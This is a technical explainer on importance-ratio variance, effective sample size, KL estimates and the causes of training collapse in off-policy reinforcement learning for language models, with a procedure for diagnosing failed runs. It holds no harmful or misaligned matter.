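In one of Elvira and colleagues' simulations, the target is a normal distribution with mean 0, and the samples come from a normal distribution with mean d. They estimate the average of x, which is also the gradient of log π with respect to the mean of such a policy. The ESS formula overestimated the true effective sample size at every shift they plotted, and the gap widened with d. For very large batches, the overestimate works out to a factor of 1 + d², or 5 at d = 2. The samples with the largest ratios are also furthest from the mean.

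The formula can also underestimate the effective sample size (ESS). When Elvira and colleagues drew samples from a wider distribution than the target, the estimate was sometimes better than with samples from the target itself, because the wider distribution covered the influential outer values more often. In those cases the true ESS was larger than the number of samples, but the formula can never give a value above that number. A low ESS from the formula therefore does not prove that the gradient is noisy.

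A high ESS also doesn't prove that a batch is informative. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 fresh attempts have an ESS of exactly 1,000, but about nine in ten such batches contain no solution.

The advantage and the gradient norm enter alongside the ratio. Huang and colleagues write the average squared size of one response's contribution as

E_μ[ w² · A² · ‖∇ log π‖² ]

where A is the reward minus a baseline. The variance is this quantity minus the squared size of the true gradient. Suppose two of the eight responses succeed, which gives GRPO advantages of 1.73 for successes and −0.58 for failures. If the response with the ratio of 20 is a failure, w²A² is 133. If it is a success, w²A² is 1,200, with no change in the ESS.

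Elvira and colleagues propose an alternative ESS that replaces each weight with w_i|h_i|, where h is the quantity being averaged. For a gradient, |h_i| can be the norm of response i's contribution. If the response with the ratio of 20 has zero advantage, this ESS is 5.8. If that response's contribution has five times the norm of each of the others, the ESS is 1.1. This ESS still measures only concentration, because norms do not show whether contributions point in the same direction or cancel.

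Ordinary training adds the gradients together, so it doesn't produce a norm for each response. Huang and colleagues' implementation, which also uses the norms to set a baseline, adds 19 per cent to the time per step. They tested two substitutes that require less computation, response length and a quantity based on the model's output probabilities, but neither tracked the true norms reliably.

### What a run can log

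Training frameworks can calculate most of the usual measures from log-probabilities they already have. The *Training-Inference-Mismatch* guide in the documentation for Swift, a language-model training framework, lists two KL estimates, chi-square estimates, a normalised ESS and the mean weight. The table shows several measures for the eight-weight batch, with and without the largest ratio.

| Measure | All eight ratios | Without the ratio of 20 |
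|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 3.25 | 0.86 |
| ESS | 1.7 of 8 | 5.8 of 7 |
| Estimated χ²: mean squared ratio − 1 | 49.8 | −0.11 |
| Estimated KL(μ‖π): minus the mean log-ratio | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Estimated KL(μ‖π): mean of w − log w − 1 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| Estimated KL(π‖μ): mean of w · log w | 7.5 | −0.03 |
| Mean squared log-ratio | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| Maximum ratio | 20 | 1.5 |

The negative of the mean log-ratio gives the most misleading result, because ratios above and below 1 offset one another. The four ratios below 1 add 2.6 to the sum, but the ratio of 20 alone subtracts 3.0, so the total is negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Removing the response with that ratio would make the policies look further apart, even though it is the most dangerous response in the batch. Zheng and colleagues point out that large ratios reduce this estimate even though they can destabilise training.

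Swift also logs the mean of w − log w − 1 under the name K3. Since w averages 1 under μ, adding w − 1 to −log w doesn't change its expected value. None of the values being averaged is negative, so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel.

Swift's two estimates are both of KL(μ‖π), but the lower bound on the variance uses KL(π‖μ). Multiplying each log-ratio by its ratio w before averaging gives an estimate of KL(π‖μ), because E_μ[w log w] = KL(π‖μ). This estimate depends almost entirely on the largest ratios. In the eight-weight batch, the estimate is 7.5 with the ratio of 20 and about zero without it.

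Zheng and colleagues recommend the mean squared log-ratio, which they use to choose tokens to leave out of an update. Its terms cannot cancel either, and it is close to the chi-square divergence when the ratios are near 1. The two differ widely for extreme ratios, since a ratio of 20 contributes 9 to the sum of squared log-ratios but 400 to the sum of squared ratios. A ratio of 0.05 also contributes 9 to the sum of squared log-ratios, although a near-zero weight cannot cause a large update. Zheng and colleagues prove that if every ratio lies between 1/R and R, the chi-square divergence is at most R² times the mean squared log-ratio. With R = 20, that bound is 614 for this batch, while the estimated divergence is 49.8, so the mean squared log-ratio gives little information about the variance unless the ratios are known to be moderate.

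A measure's name may not show whether it uses token or sequence ratios. With a chi-square divergence of 0.001 per token, the ESS ratio over tokens is 0.999. At the same per-token divergence, the theoretical value over whole responses of 8,000 tokens, 1/exp(D2), is about 0.0003.

Swift's sequence-level chi-square can also mislead, because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. According to its guide, Swift does this to keep the value on a similar scale to the token-level one. But taking the T-th root of a response's ratio removes nearly all the spread. Under the log-normal model, the 8,000-token responses have a true ratio variance of about 3,000, while the expected value of Swift's measure is −0.001. Anyone who trains on full sequence ratios has to calculate their variance separately.

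The maximum ratio is easy to interpret and identifies a response to inspect, but it tends to rise with batch size even if the policies stay the same. The gradient norm depends on the advantages and gradients as well as the ratios. In Huang and colleagues' tool-use run, it spiked briefly before the collapse. However, it is a single measurement of the update's size, so it shows neither the update's variance nor a change in its direction.

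### Batches that miss the tail

Removing the ratio of 20 simulates a batch that never sampled that response. The only hint of a problem in the remaining seven ratios is their mean of 0.86, which is below the true mean of 1. In a batch this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Larger batches can have the same problem. For the 8,000-token responses in the previous section, a typical batch of 1,000 would have an ESS of about 15. The theoretical value, B/exp(D2), is 0.34, but an ESS computed from a batch cannot be below 1. The mean ratio in such a batch is typically around 0.7. A mean sequence ratio that stays well below 1 over many batches therefore suggests that they are missing the rare, large ratios, provided the mean is computed before any truncation or masking.

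*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest ratios in the sample. For S samples, the fit uses the largest 0.2·S or 3√S ratios, whichever is fewer. It gives a shape parameter k, which is larger for heavier tails. The fitted distribution has finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1.

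Their method also replaces the largest ratios with smoothed values from the fitted distribution. They consider the resulting estimate reliable if k is below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

According to R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic* page, which covers a software package for the method, this rule replaced fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. For Huang and colleagues' batches of 64, 512 and 2,048 responses, it gives thresholds of about 0.45, 0.63 and 0.70, and the fit would use the largest 12, 67 and 135 ratios, respectively. A batch of eight responses is too small because the fit would use only one ratio.

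When k is between 0.5 and 1, the error of plain importance sampling shrinks in proportion to S^(k−1) instead of S^(−1/2). At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, instead of four times as many. Language-model ratios have an upper limit, but Vehtari and colleagues show that k is still useful when the limit is very high. At practical sample sizes, such ratios behave much like ratios with infinite variance. In the 8,000-token example, fitting the tail of a typical batch of 1,000 would give a k of about 1.1, well above the threshold of 0.67.

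The estimated variance cannot be used to detect an infinite true variance. In a simulation in the earlier, 2015 version of Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry's *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, the estimate was finite in every sample even though the true variance was infinite.

The Pareto check extrapolates from large ratios in the batch to larger ones outside it, so it fails if the extreme ratios come from a kind of response that the batch does not contain. In the earlier example of a rare event with a ratio of 10,000, nearly every batch contains only identical ratios, so there is no tail to fit. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest fitting the tail of the ratio multiplied by the quantity being averaged. For training, that product could be the ratio times the advantage, with separate fits for the positive and negative tails.

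### Which tokens have extreme ratios

A token's ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its probability under the sampling policy μ, because its probability under the learning policy is at most 1. A token that μ chose with probability 0.9 has a ratio of at most 1.11. Only tokens with a probability below 0.05 under μ can have a ratio above 20.

Researchers at Northeastern University, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University examine the typical spread in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026). A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δ, the ratio of a token with probability p is approximately

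1 + (1 − p)·Δ_token − Σ p_j·Δ_j

where the sum runs over all other tokens. Suppose the changes are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The ratio's variance is then σ² times (1 − p)² plus the squared probabilities of the other tokens. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The variance is therefore between one and two times σ²(1 − p)².

Measurements on 54,173 tokens came close to this prediction, even though real updates do not change logits independently. The fitted variance was proportional to (1 − p) raised to the power 1.90 ± 0.14, compared with a predicted power of 2. By that fit, a token with probability 0.1 has about 65 times the ratio variance of one with probability 0.9. The predicted variance differs mainly between near-certain tokens and other tokens, since lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raises it by only about a quarter.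 The formula also assumes small updates, so it does not predict the occasional token whose probability rises a thousandfold.

Zheng and colleagues found a related pattern in 90 million tokens from a run with a staleness of 256 updates. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the higher the average entropy at that position. Extreme ratios thus tend to occur where several continuations are plausible.

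The same factor of 1 − p appears in the gradient, because it is the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit. Unlikely tokens therefore tend to have both widely spread ratios and large gradients. This contradicts the assumption behind the 1/ESS rule, and an ESS calculated from token ratios tends to understate the noise before clipping.

Clipping changes which tokens dominate the gradient. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, unlikely tokens produced the largest gradients when the policies were close. As the policies diverged, clipping removed many of those tokens, and more likely tokens dominated instead. The angle between the clipped and on-policy gradients averaged about 47 degrees, but the two were similar in size, so a chart of the gradient norm would not have shown the difference.

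### Heavy-tailed gradients before language models

In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of ratios and advantages. They trained simulated robots on eight control tasks using PPO without clipping. They measured how heavy-tailed the gradients were by calculating the kurtosis of the gradient norms, which gives great weight to outliers because it uses the fourth power of each norm's distance from the mean.

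The gradients were heavy-tailed even on the first step after collecting data, when every ratio is 1, and became more so during training. Dividing the gradients by the advantages removed the heavy tails, which identified the advantages as the source. The outlying advantages were mainly negative. On later steps with the same data, both the gradients and the ratios became more heavy-tailed, and dividing the gradients by the ratios removed this increase.

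Garg and colleagues then raised the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 and 30. The ratios became more heavy-tailed, rewards fell and training became unstable, but the KL divergence stayed within the range they considered a trust region. A run can therefore deteriorate while its KL divergence looks acceptable, though the experiment does not prove that the ratios alone caused the decline, because the extra passes also change how closely the policy fits each batch.

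Garg and colleagues also replaced clipping with a robust average. Their method splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block and takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. It performed nearly as well as standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks. They concluded that PPO's clipping works mainly by limiting heavy tails.

Later work on language models supports the link between ratios and instability, with two qualifications. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping on stale data disproportionately affects high-entropy tokens, which they consider the most informative, so limiting the tails also hinders learning. Advantages are also a less likely source of outliers in GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps every advantage within √(G − 1) of zero for a group of G responses, or about 2.6 for a group of eight,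 but full sequence ratios have no comparable limit.

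## Deciding whether ratio variance caused a collapse

Importance ratios are usually extreme by the time a run has collapsed. This doesn't show that they caused the collapse, because anything that changes the policy quickly also makes the ratios more extreme. The most common explanation is that ratio variance and policy divergence reinforce each other, which makes the variance both a cause and a symptom. Other researchers blame the lack of a limit on how far each update moves the policy, training on text that the policy would no longer write, or the effect of particular rewards and penalties on the next-token distribution.

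### The feedback loop and what it predicts

The loop starts with ordinary staleness. After a few updates, the learning policy differs from the sampling policy, so the sequence ratios spread out and a few responses get most of the weight. The gradient then depends mostly on those few responses, so its direction is partly random. The update moves the policy further from the one that sampled the responses still in the queue, so their ratios are even more uneven when the trainer reaches them.

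The last step needs an argument, since random noise might be expected to cancel out. It doesn't cancel in the KL divergence, which for small updates grows with the square of the weight change. If the gradient estimate is the true gradient g plus noise with covariance Σ, and the step size is η, one update produces an expected divergence of

E[KL] ≈ ½ η² ( gᵀFg + tr(FΣ) )

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The term tr(FΣ) adds up the noise in every direction, weighted by how strongly the policy responds to a change in that direction. It is positive even when the noise averages to zero, and under the 1/ESS rule it doubles when the ESS halves. Gradient-norm clipping and the Adam optimiser weaken this link, because both limit how much a large gradient can enlarge the update.

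In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study noise in a setting without importance ratios. A model trains repeatedly on its own fresh samples, and every sample gets the same reward, so the expected gradient is zero and only sampling noise moves the weights. They prove that this noise lowers the policy's expected entropy, provided entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. The result holds even if every reward is −1. Noise that averages to zero can therefore change a policy systematically, but the theorem concerns gradual entropy loss and does not predict a sudden collapse.

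A simple calculation shows how the loop could produce one. Let D be the order-2 Rényi divergence between the two policies over a whole response. Suppose that intended learning contributes D_s during each lag period, and that noise from equally weighted data would add a. Uneven weights multiply the noise by exp(D), so the next period's divergence is

D_next = D_s + a · exp(D)

With a = 0.1 and D_s = 1, D settles at 1.41. With D_s = 1.4, it never settles.

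| Lag periods | D | Theoretical ESS ratio, exp(−D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 2.88 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 3.81 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 5.90 | 0.003 |
| 13 | 38 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The divergence rises slowly for about ten periods and then increases sharply. The threshold is D_s = −log(a) − 1, or 1.30 here, so a small increase in staleness or response length could make a stable run fail. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out clipping, caps on the weights and the optimiser.

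Each stage of the loop makes a prediction that a training log can contradict.

| Stage | Expected in the log | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The policies diverge | Mean squared log-ratio rises above its level on fresh data | Collapse while the policies are as close as on fresh data |
| The weights concentrate | ESS ratio falls and the largest weight's share rises | Collapse with the ESS ratio near its baseline |
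| The update becomes noisy | Gradients from two halves of a batch disagree more | The halves agree as well as usual until the collapse |
| The noisy update adds divergence | Divergence jumps most after batches with a low ESS | Jumps are unrelated to the preceding ESS |

### Runs in which the ESS fell first

The *Stable Asynchrony* experiments by Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this order of events. In their competition-maths run with Qwen2.5-7B and a lag of ten updates, the ESS ratio declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence spiked and accuracy fell. The run used 512 responses per batch and capped sequence ratios at 8. The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school maths problems with a lag of 12. Runs that stayed stable kept a high ESS ratio.

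The loop would produce this order, but the order could also arise because the ESS is more sensitive than the KL divergence. Responses in the 7-billion-parameter run had up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, a per-token KL divergence of 0.0005, spread evenly, gives a theoretical ESS ratio of only 0.13. A KL divergence that small would look like zero on a chart scaled to fit a later spike. The ESS of the sequence ratios will therefore tend to fall before the KL divergence visibly rises, whatever makes the policies diverge. The traces are stronger evidence that a low ESS gives early warning of collapse than that it causes collapse.

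The cap raises a further difficulty, because the collapsing ESS was computed from the raw ratios, while no weight in the update could exceed 8. The mean square of the capped weights is at most 8 times their mean, which is at most 1. So if gradient sizes are unrelated to the ratios, the noise is no worse than in a batch of 512/8 = 64 equally weighted responses. In the calculation above, the same cap would keep D at or below 2.2, yet the real run collapsed.

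One possible answer is that a cap limits the size of the noise without preventing one response from dominating. If one weight is 8 and the other 511 are close to zero, the gradient is small, but its direction comes almost entirely from that one response. Adam divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so it can partly restore the size of a small gradient. Capping also biases the gradient, which could itself do damage.

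Changing the baseline tests the link between noise and collapse more directly. Huang and colleagues kept the capped ratios but chose the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. In the maths runs with a lag of ten, this change alone improved stability and accuracy. A baseline built from one of the unreliable substitutes for the gradient norms did not prevent collapse. The improvement may not come from lower variance alone, because changing the baseline also shifts the expected gradient when the weights are capped. If the weights were uncapped, the expected gradient would stay the same, so an improvement would point to noise. Changing the baseline also changes how strongly training penalises each failure, which matters for some of the rival explanations.

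### Delayed data and unclipped training

In *GEPO*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow network between one machine that trained the model and four that generated text. Delays of up to 1,800 seconds made the data up to 64 updates old. Longer delays were associated with higher KL divergence, higher ratio variance and a larger error in the estimated average advantage. The pairwise correlations among these three quantities ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

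The correlations confirm the early stages of the loop, but they provide little evidence about collapse. The KL divergence and the ratio variance are both computed from the same ratios, and the third quantity is the error of an average weighted by those ratios, so all three would rise together even in a run that never failed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues warn that correlation does not establish causation, and report that among runs with identical delays, some collapsed and others did not.

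The training curves also include spikes in ratio variance without a collapse. With delays of up to 64 updates, both GRPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens, had sharp spikes in ratio variance and large swings in gradient norm. GRPO's reward still rose slowly, while GSPO became unstable between steps 500 and 700. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, GRPO's average accuracy ended at 55.8 per cent, close to its best of 56.6, but GSPO's fell from 58.4 to 46.4. The effect of a variance spike therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the ratios.

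Zheng and colleagues attribute the late collapse of their unclipped runs, which trained on data 256 updates old, to uncontrolled variance. The runs succeeded for a long time and then failed abruptly, which resembles the pattern in the calculation above. But removing the clip both lets large ratios into the gradient and removes the limit on the policy's movement, so comparing runs with and without it can't show which effect caused the collapse.

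Standard clipping removed 1.22 per cent of tokens on the stale data, but their remedy kept training stable by masking only the 0.06 per cent with the most extreme ratios. The mask covers tokens with very high ratios and positive advantage, and tokens with very low ratios and negative advantage. A token with a ratio of 0.001 has almost no weight, so removing it hardly changes the variance. Because the mask removes both kinds of token, its success does not show which kind caused the instability.

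### Learning rate, KL penalty and runs without delay

Huang and colleagues repeated the ten-update-lag maths run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶. The model avoided catastrophic collapse but learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. They describe its ESS as similar to that of their own stabilised method, so the ESS was probably high in both runs. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can survive a low ESS if its steps are small enough.

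The loop would produce this result. If the steps are ten times smaller and point in the same directions, the weights move a tenth as far during the lag, and the KL divergence is about a hundredth as large. But smaller steps would also help if the problem were excessive movement or harmful penalties, so although lowering the learning rate is a useful remedy, its success is almost no help in identifying the cause.

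In another control, they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward in the grade-school maths run with a lag of 12. Training still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. This is weak evidence against the loop because the penalty measured the distance from a fixed reference policy, not from the sampling policy. The penalty was also mild, because with their coefficient of 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 over a whole response reduces the reward by only 0.1, while a correct answer earns 1.

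The hardware further complicates this control, because Huang and colleagues deliberately ran the grade-school experiments on GPUs known for larger numerical differences between generation and training software. Earlier researchers had reported collapse on such GPUs even without policy lag. The run without lag trained smoothly here, so these differences were not enough to cause a collapse by themselves, but they may have contributed to the collapses at a lag of 12.

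*GEPO* also reports collapses in runs with no delay. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 21.5 per cent before training. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Method | No delay: best | No delay: final | Up to 64 updates: best | Up to 64 updates: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
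| GRPO | 44.2 | 19.0 | 38.9 | 37.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.5 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| GSPO | 44.6 | 24.3 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 to the delayed runs only. In separate tests, they found that too small a coefficient made delayed training less stable. The penalty may account for the difference between GRPO's two final scores, so that difference doesn't show that delay protects a run.

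The no-delay results still show that, even without stale data, GRPO can end up worse than the untrained model. Training-inference mismatch may have contributed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues generated text with vLLM but calculated the ratio's denominator with the training software, so the ratio could not correct the mismatch.

### A missing limit on policy movement

Clipping keeps some large ratios out of the gradient and also stops the policy from moving further on tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot. Zhang, Kim and colleagues separated these two effects in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with two updates per batch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

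| Gradient multiplied by the ratio | Clip in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stable |
| No | Yes | Stable, with slightly slower improvement |
| Yes | No | Unstable |
| No | No | Unstable |

The last row is the most informative, because ratio variance cannot add noise to a gradient that contains no ratio. A similar objective with neither ratio nor clip collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs. Adding a sufficiently strong KL penalty, which also limits the policy's movement, made this objective stable.

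The clip was not always necessary. Without it, Dr. GRPO was still stable after 300 steps and reached a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the full method. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, because Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation that enlarges advantages in groups where nearly all responses have the same reward. On this view, the need for a trust region depends on how large the updates are.

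These experiments show that training can collapse without ratio variance, but they provide little evidence about very stale data. With two updates per batch, the data are at most one update old and most token ratios are close to 1, so removing the ratio from the gradient changes little. A method without ratios remained stable with 16 updates per batch, but Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect the ratio correction to matter more as data become older.

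They also added a KL penalty toward a reference policy to their earlier one-update-per-batch test, in which GRPO had collapsed with every ratio fixed at 1. Training still collapsed, with the reward falling to zero around step 900. The penalty coefficient was 0.001, the same as in Huang and colleagues' control. The two failures suggest that a penalty this small does not prevent collapse, whatever the cause.

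### Training on text the policy would no longer write

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used much older data, training a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 1,024 updates on each set of responses. With clip limits of 0.8 and 1.2, accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, it rose quickly and later collapsed, much like Zheng and colleagues' unclipped runs.

In the collapsing runs, the average token ratio fell sharply among responses with negative advantage because training had pushed their probabilities far below the original values. In stable runs, the ratio stayed close to 1. Tian and colleagues then identified negative-advantage tokens with a ratio below 0.0001, which they call triggers, and tested which parts of the responses containing them caused the collapse.

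| Tokens masked in negative-advantage responses | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Only the triggers | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response, once it contains a trigger | Stable |

The harmful tokens were therefore the ones that followed a trigger and had less extreme ratios themselves. This happens because a token's ratio leaves out the ratios of the tokens before it. Suppose the first token of a response has a ratio of 0.00001 and the second has a ratio of 1. The learning policy would almost never reach the second token, and the full sequence ratio would give the response a weight of 0.00001. A token-level method gives the second token a weight of 1, so it keeps training on that token at full strength.

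This is a failure of bias, and ratio variance plays little part in it. Tian and colleagues prove a bound on the chi-square divergence between the prefixes in the data and those the learning policy would produce. If the retained tokens make up a share m of the data, and the learning policy reaches their prefixes at most r times as often as the sampling policy does, this divergence is at least

m(1 − r)²/r

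With m = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, the bound is about 100. However, it applies to χ²(μ‖π), whereas the variance of the importance ratio is χ²(π‖μ). These tokens contribute at most 0.01 to that variance, because their prefix ratios are close to zero. A run can therefore fail in this way without any large ratio, and its negative-advantage tokens would be more informative than its maximum weight.

Large ratios still caused harm in the same experiments. In runs that masked the whole response after a trigger, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 48.0 per cent with an upper clip limit of 5 and 43.6 per cent with no upper limit. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they measure the loss in performance but can't be used to tell whether the run without the limit collapsed.

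### Rewards and penalties that reshape the distribution

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, explain collapse without reference to the distance between the policies. They look at how an update on one token changes the probabilities of all the others. If the sampled token has probability p_s and advantage A, a small update with step size η on the scores behind the distribution changes the probability of another token i by approximately

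η · A · p_i · (C − p_s − p_i)

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. They call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley if it is lower.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so C is 0.46. Rewarding the least likely token with an advantage of 1 raises its probability by 0.126η and lowers the most likely token's by 0.144η. The middle token's probability rises by 0.018η, even though that token was not rewarded. These changes flatten the distribution. Penalising the most likely token also flattens it, but penalising the least likely token sharpens it.

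To test these effects separately, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems using only one kind of token at a time.

| Tokens trained on | Predicted effect on entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks with positive advantage | Usually falls | Stable, but reward soon levels off |
| Peaks with negative advantage | Usually rises | Rapid collapse into increasingly random text |
| Valleys with positive advantage | Rises | Rapid collapse into increasingly random text |
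| Valleys with negative advantage | Falls | Early improvement, then collapse into repetitive or generic text |

Penalties for unlikely tokens are thus only one of several routes to collapse, and a comparatively slow one. YSS and colleagues' clipping experiments give another reason not to blame these penalties alone. On a question-answering task, they tightened the lower clip limit, which removed more of the negative-advantage tokens whose probabilities had already fallen a long way. Training still collapsed, and entropy did not decrease. Ratio clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens, and penalties on those tokens lower entropy, so clipping them removes updates that would offset the ones that raise it. In tests on two other models, tighter clipping also failed to improve stability reliably.

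Training on only one kind of token can show that its updates cause a collapse when nothing offsets them, but not that they cause one in a normal run, where the four kinds partly balance each other. When YSS and colleagues trained on all tokens with positive advantage, the model did about as well as with ordinary training, even though training on only the unlikely ones among these tokens had caused a collapse.

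Results from Zhang, Kim and colleagues support the concern about penalising likely text. They stabilised training by skipping responses whose geometric mean token probability exceeded about 0.86. When they skipped only the likely responses with positive advantage and kept the penalised ones, training collapsed. Skipping the same proportion at random also led to collapse, within 100 steps, so the benefit did not come simply from training on less data.

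### A procedure for diagnosing a run

A diagnosis requires data from before the failure. Runs at risk of collapse should keep a rolling set of recent checkpoints, including the optimiser's state, and the batches used between them. For every token, the batches should include the probabilities that the generation software and the trainer each computed with the same weights. Without both probabilities, an investigator can't separate staleness from training-inference mismatch.

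**Whether ratio variance could have caused the collapse depends on how the ratio entered the update.** If the trainer made one update per batch and calculated the denominator itself, every ratio was 1 and ratio variance added no noise. If the weights were capped at c, their average square was at most c, however large the raw variance was. A token-level method doesn't multiply the gradient by sequence ratios, so a sharp drop in their ESS shows only that the policies diverged.

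**It helps to find out which measure changed first.** The useful measures are the ESS of the raw ratios and of the weights used, the mean squared log-ratio, entropy, gradient norm, held-out accuracy, and the average token ratio split by the sign of the advantage. Each measure needs a baseline from a few fresh batches and should be logged at every step, because widely spaced measurements can miss the order of changes. The *Stable Asynchrony* traces show that an early fall in the ESS is consistent with the loop but does not confirm it.

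**Measure the noise before the collapse.** Load a checkpoint from shortly before the failure, split a saved batch into two halves with different prompts and calculate each half's gradient, g₁ and g₂, without updating the model. The noise in the two halves is independent, so g₁·g₂ averages to the squared length of the true gradient, while ‖g₁‖² and ‖g₂‖² also include noise. The quantity

2 g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

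is near 1 when the signal dominates and near 0 when noise does. It varies a lot from one batch to the next, so it should be averaged over several batches and compared with the value on fresh data. Recalculating the gradient without the most heavily weighted response shows whether that response determines the direction. If noise is no greater than on fresh data, the loop is an unlikely explanation.

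**Restart from the checkpoint with one change at a time.** The table lists a change that targets each explanation.

| Suspected cause | Sign before the collapse | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio variance | Low ESS in the weights used; gradient halves disagree | Larger batches of equally stale data, with the same number of updates |
| No effective trust region | Large policy changes per update, even with ratios near 1 | Keep the ratio out of the gradient but add or restore a limit on movement |
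| Training after improbable prefixes | Average ratio falls among negative-advantage tokens | Mask the tokens that follow a very low ratio |
| Penalties on failed responses | Entropy moves steadily away from its usual range | Train only on responses with positive advantage |
| Training-inference mismatch | The two programs disagree at identical weights | Generate text with the training software for a short test |

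The cleanest test of ratio variance is to increase the batch size while keeping the number of updates and their staleness the same, because this reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Tian and colleagues varied the batch size on a fixed set of responses, but their larger batches also meant fewer updates and less staleness, so noise was not the only thing that changed. If training still collapses with larger batches, the result is less conclusive, because when the ratios are heavy-tailed, even a batch four times as large may contain too few of the responses that matter.

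Some changes are poor tests because they address several causes at once. Using fresh data removes staleness and all its effects, and a lower learning rate slows every kind of failure. Masking all extreme ratios can remove both the high ratios that add variance and the low ones that mark improbable prefixes, so it helps to mask each group in a separate run.

Each test also needs to be repeated, because in the *GEPO* experiments the same delay only sometimes led to collapse. Restarting the unmodified run several times from the same checkpoint, with different random seeds, shows how often it collapses. If it collapses half the time, one stable run after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. Five stable runs in a row would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the change had no effect.

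## Keeping the sampling and learning policies close

Keeping the two policies close prevents extreme importance ratios, so there is less to correct afterwards. The best way to do this depends on why the policies differ. Fresher data reduce staleness and more precise arithmetic reduces rounding errors, but neither helps with the other problem.

| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
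| Fewer updates per batch | Divergence from reusing a batch | Smaller generation batches, which underuse the hardware |
| Lower learning rate | Divergence from batch reuse and staleness | Slower learning |
| Staleness limit | Age of the data | Idle processors if the limit is tight |
| New weights during generation | Age of the later tokens in a response | Brief pauses; responses that mix several policies |
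| FP16 numbers instead of BF16 | Rounding differences between generator and trainer | Narrower range of numbers |
| Replaying expert routing | Routing differences in mixture-of-experts models | Slightly slower training and some CPU memory |
| Discarding badly mismatched responses | Extreme mismatch on single tokens | Lost data, especially long responses |

### Fewer and smaller updates on each batch

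For small updates, the divergence grows with the square of the weight change, so repeated steps on one batch add up quickly. If eight updates all point in the same direction, the eighth starts seven steps from the sampling policy, where the divergence is about 49 times its value after one step. If the directions are unrelated, the factor is closer to 7. A lower learning rate also reduces the divergence but slows learning.

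Piché and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 32 updates per batch. The runs with 8 and 16 updates gained the same reward per sample, while the run with 32 eventually fell behind and became unstable. The ESS also declined during training with 16 updates, so a run can tolerate some decline.

Making fewer updates per batch means generating fewer responses at a time. With 1,024 responses per update and 128 GPUs, a batch for 32 updates gives each GPU 256 responses to generate, while a batch for 8 updates gives it only 64. On one GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model, throughput rose almost in proportion to the batch size up to 128, so the smaller batch would leave much of the GPUs' capacity unused.

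A system can also use all of a large generation batch in one update. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, trained on 2,048 responses at a time, with either eight updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or one update at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The higher rate partly makes up for the fewer updates.

### TRPO's explicit limit on KL divergence

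*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, which limits the divergence directly. Each update maximises the average ratio times advantage, subject to

KL(μ‖π) ≤ δ

In theory the limit should hold in every state, which for a language model means after every possible prefix. TRPO limits the average over visited states instead, and this performed about as well in its experiments. A limit on the average still allows a large divergence on a few prompts, and those prompts can contribute nearly all of the ratio's variance.

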